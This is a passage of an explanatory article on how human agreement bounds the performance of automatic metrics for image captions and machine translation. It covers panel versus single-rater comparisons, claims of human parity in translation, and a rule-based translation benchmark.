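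The human figure reflects pooled judgements rather than one person's ability. Three workers judged each triplet, so each prediction combines up to 72 judgements, and an individual would almost certainly do worse.

Vedantam and colleagues call human performance a "loose bound" on what to expect from metrics, and a good enough metric could exceed it. Let *a* be the chance that one half of the votes picks the caption that people in general would find more typical. The two halves agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

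$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

A perfect metric would always pick the more typical caption, so it would match the answer key whenever the key was right. *A* is 0.90 and *a* is 0.95 for photographs, and they are 0.83 and 0.91 for clip art. These values of *a* assume that every pair is equally hard. If some pairs are harder than others, the perfect metric's accuracy is lower than *a*, but it can't fall below *A*. The limit is therefore between 90% and 95% for photographs and between 83% and 91% for clip art. CIDEr was as good as the human panel on clip art, but a better metric might still have gained several points.

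### One rater against the average

Hirano and colleagues tested individuals instead of a panel. They chose 330 captions from Nebula, a set of rated image captions, and had four people score them without seeing references. They compared each person's scores with the dataset's existing ratings, which average about four annotators per caption. The mean Kendall correlation was 0.63.

On the full Nebula test set, the Pearl metric reached 0.55 with references and 0.53 without them, compared with 0.44 for BLEU. If there were no ties, one person would put about 82% of pairs in the same order as the average rating, Pearl 78% and BLEU 72%. The gap between BLEU, an old word-matching metric, and a human rater is therefore fairly narrow.

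A metric could pass 0.63 without understanding captions better than people do. An individual's ratings contain personal quirks, which a metric needn't share. Suppose a proportion *r* of the variation in one person's ratings reflects opinions that raters share, and the rest is personal. The Pearson correlations with the average of *m* other raters are then

$$\text{one person: } \frac{r}{\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{m}}} \qquad\qquad \text{perfect metric: } \frac{\sqrt{r}}{\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{m}}}$$

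where the perfect metric gives exactly the shared opinion. If *r* is 0.5 and *m* is 4, the person's correlation is 0.63 and the metric's is 0.89. Hirano and colleagues report Kendall correlations, so these numbers don't apply directly to Nebula, but the same reasoning does. One person's agreement with the average is a useful landmark for a metric, and a poor estimate of the best possible result.

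### Translation metrics that outrank human raters

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) added human raters to the usual comparison of translation metrics, hoping to establish an upper bound. Human agreement didn't provide one, because the raters weren't consistently better than the metrics, and the best metrics often ranked level with the raters or above them.

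This doesn't mean that the metrics recognise a good translation better than a skilled translator does. The leading metrics learn from human ratings, so they can pick up what raters have in common, including shared mistakes. A metric that agrees closely with hurried or unskilled raters may only be reproducing their judgement. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that progress now depends crucially on annotations from skilled linguists. Once a metric matches the available raters, a developer can't use their ratings to tell whether a new version is better or just closer to their habits.

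### When raters prefer machine translations

The raters' skill also affects claims that systems translate better than people. At WMT 2019, an annual evaluation of translation systems, human ratings led to claims of parity or superhuman performance for news translation in three language directions. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, identified three possible faults: raters saw too little of the surrounding text, some had limited skill in translation, and the procedure used a reference translation. Toral repeated the evaluation with changes to address these faults and rejected every claim except that of parity for English-to-German translation.

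Two of the faults concern coherence and overlap. A rater who sees sentences without enough context can't tell whether each follows sensibly from the last, so a system can appear equal to people even when its translations are less coherent as a whole. Raters who compare a candidate with a reference may also mark down good wording that differs from the reference, as BLEU does. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines the same design choices by testing how much the outcome depends on the raters, the context they see and how the references were made.

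Translation systems have improved much since then, so Toral's results don't establish whether current ones translate as well as people. They do show that how high human translations rank depends on who rates them and what the raters can see.

Ratings of recent systems can also be hard to interpret. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) print four Czech translations of one English passage from the 2026 WMT evaluation, three by systems and one by a person. Human raters gave them 70%, 90%, 90% and 100%. An automatic metric gave its highest score, 86.0%, to the translation the raters scored lowest. One passage can't show how common such disagreements are, but Zouhar and colleagues use it to ask what it means for a translation to be 90% correct.

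### Rules instead of a human score

Their benchmark avoids the problem by not using a human average. Contributors submit passages that leading systems translate badly, each with a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must follow. The first version has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. A language model checks each translation against the rules, and the translation succeeds only if it follows all of them.

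One of the inputs is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses, although sharing a men's record implies that the nurses are men. The rule forbids that word. Zouhar and colleagues argue that a model can apply such a rule even if it would have made the same mistake when translating, because the rule specifies what to look for.

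A score of 100% has a clear meaning on this benchmark, and people can reach it, since a person has already written a correct translation of every passage. But the benchmark can't show how far systems are behind people in general, because it accepts only passages that leading systems fail to translate correctly. Zouhar and colleagues say that it isn't meant to estimate quality on typical text.

The same approach could work for CommonGen. A rule for the frisbee item might require a person to throw the frisbee. BART's sentence about two dogs would then fail even though it contains all four words, and a sensible sentence could pass whatever its wording. But someone would have to write rules for every concept-set, and the rules would catch only the absurdities the rule writers anticipated.
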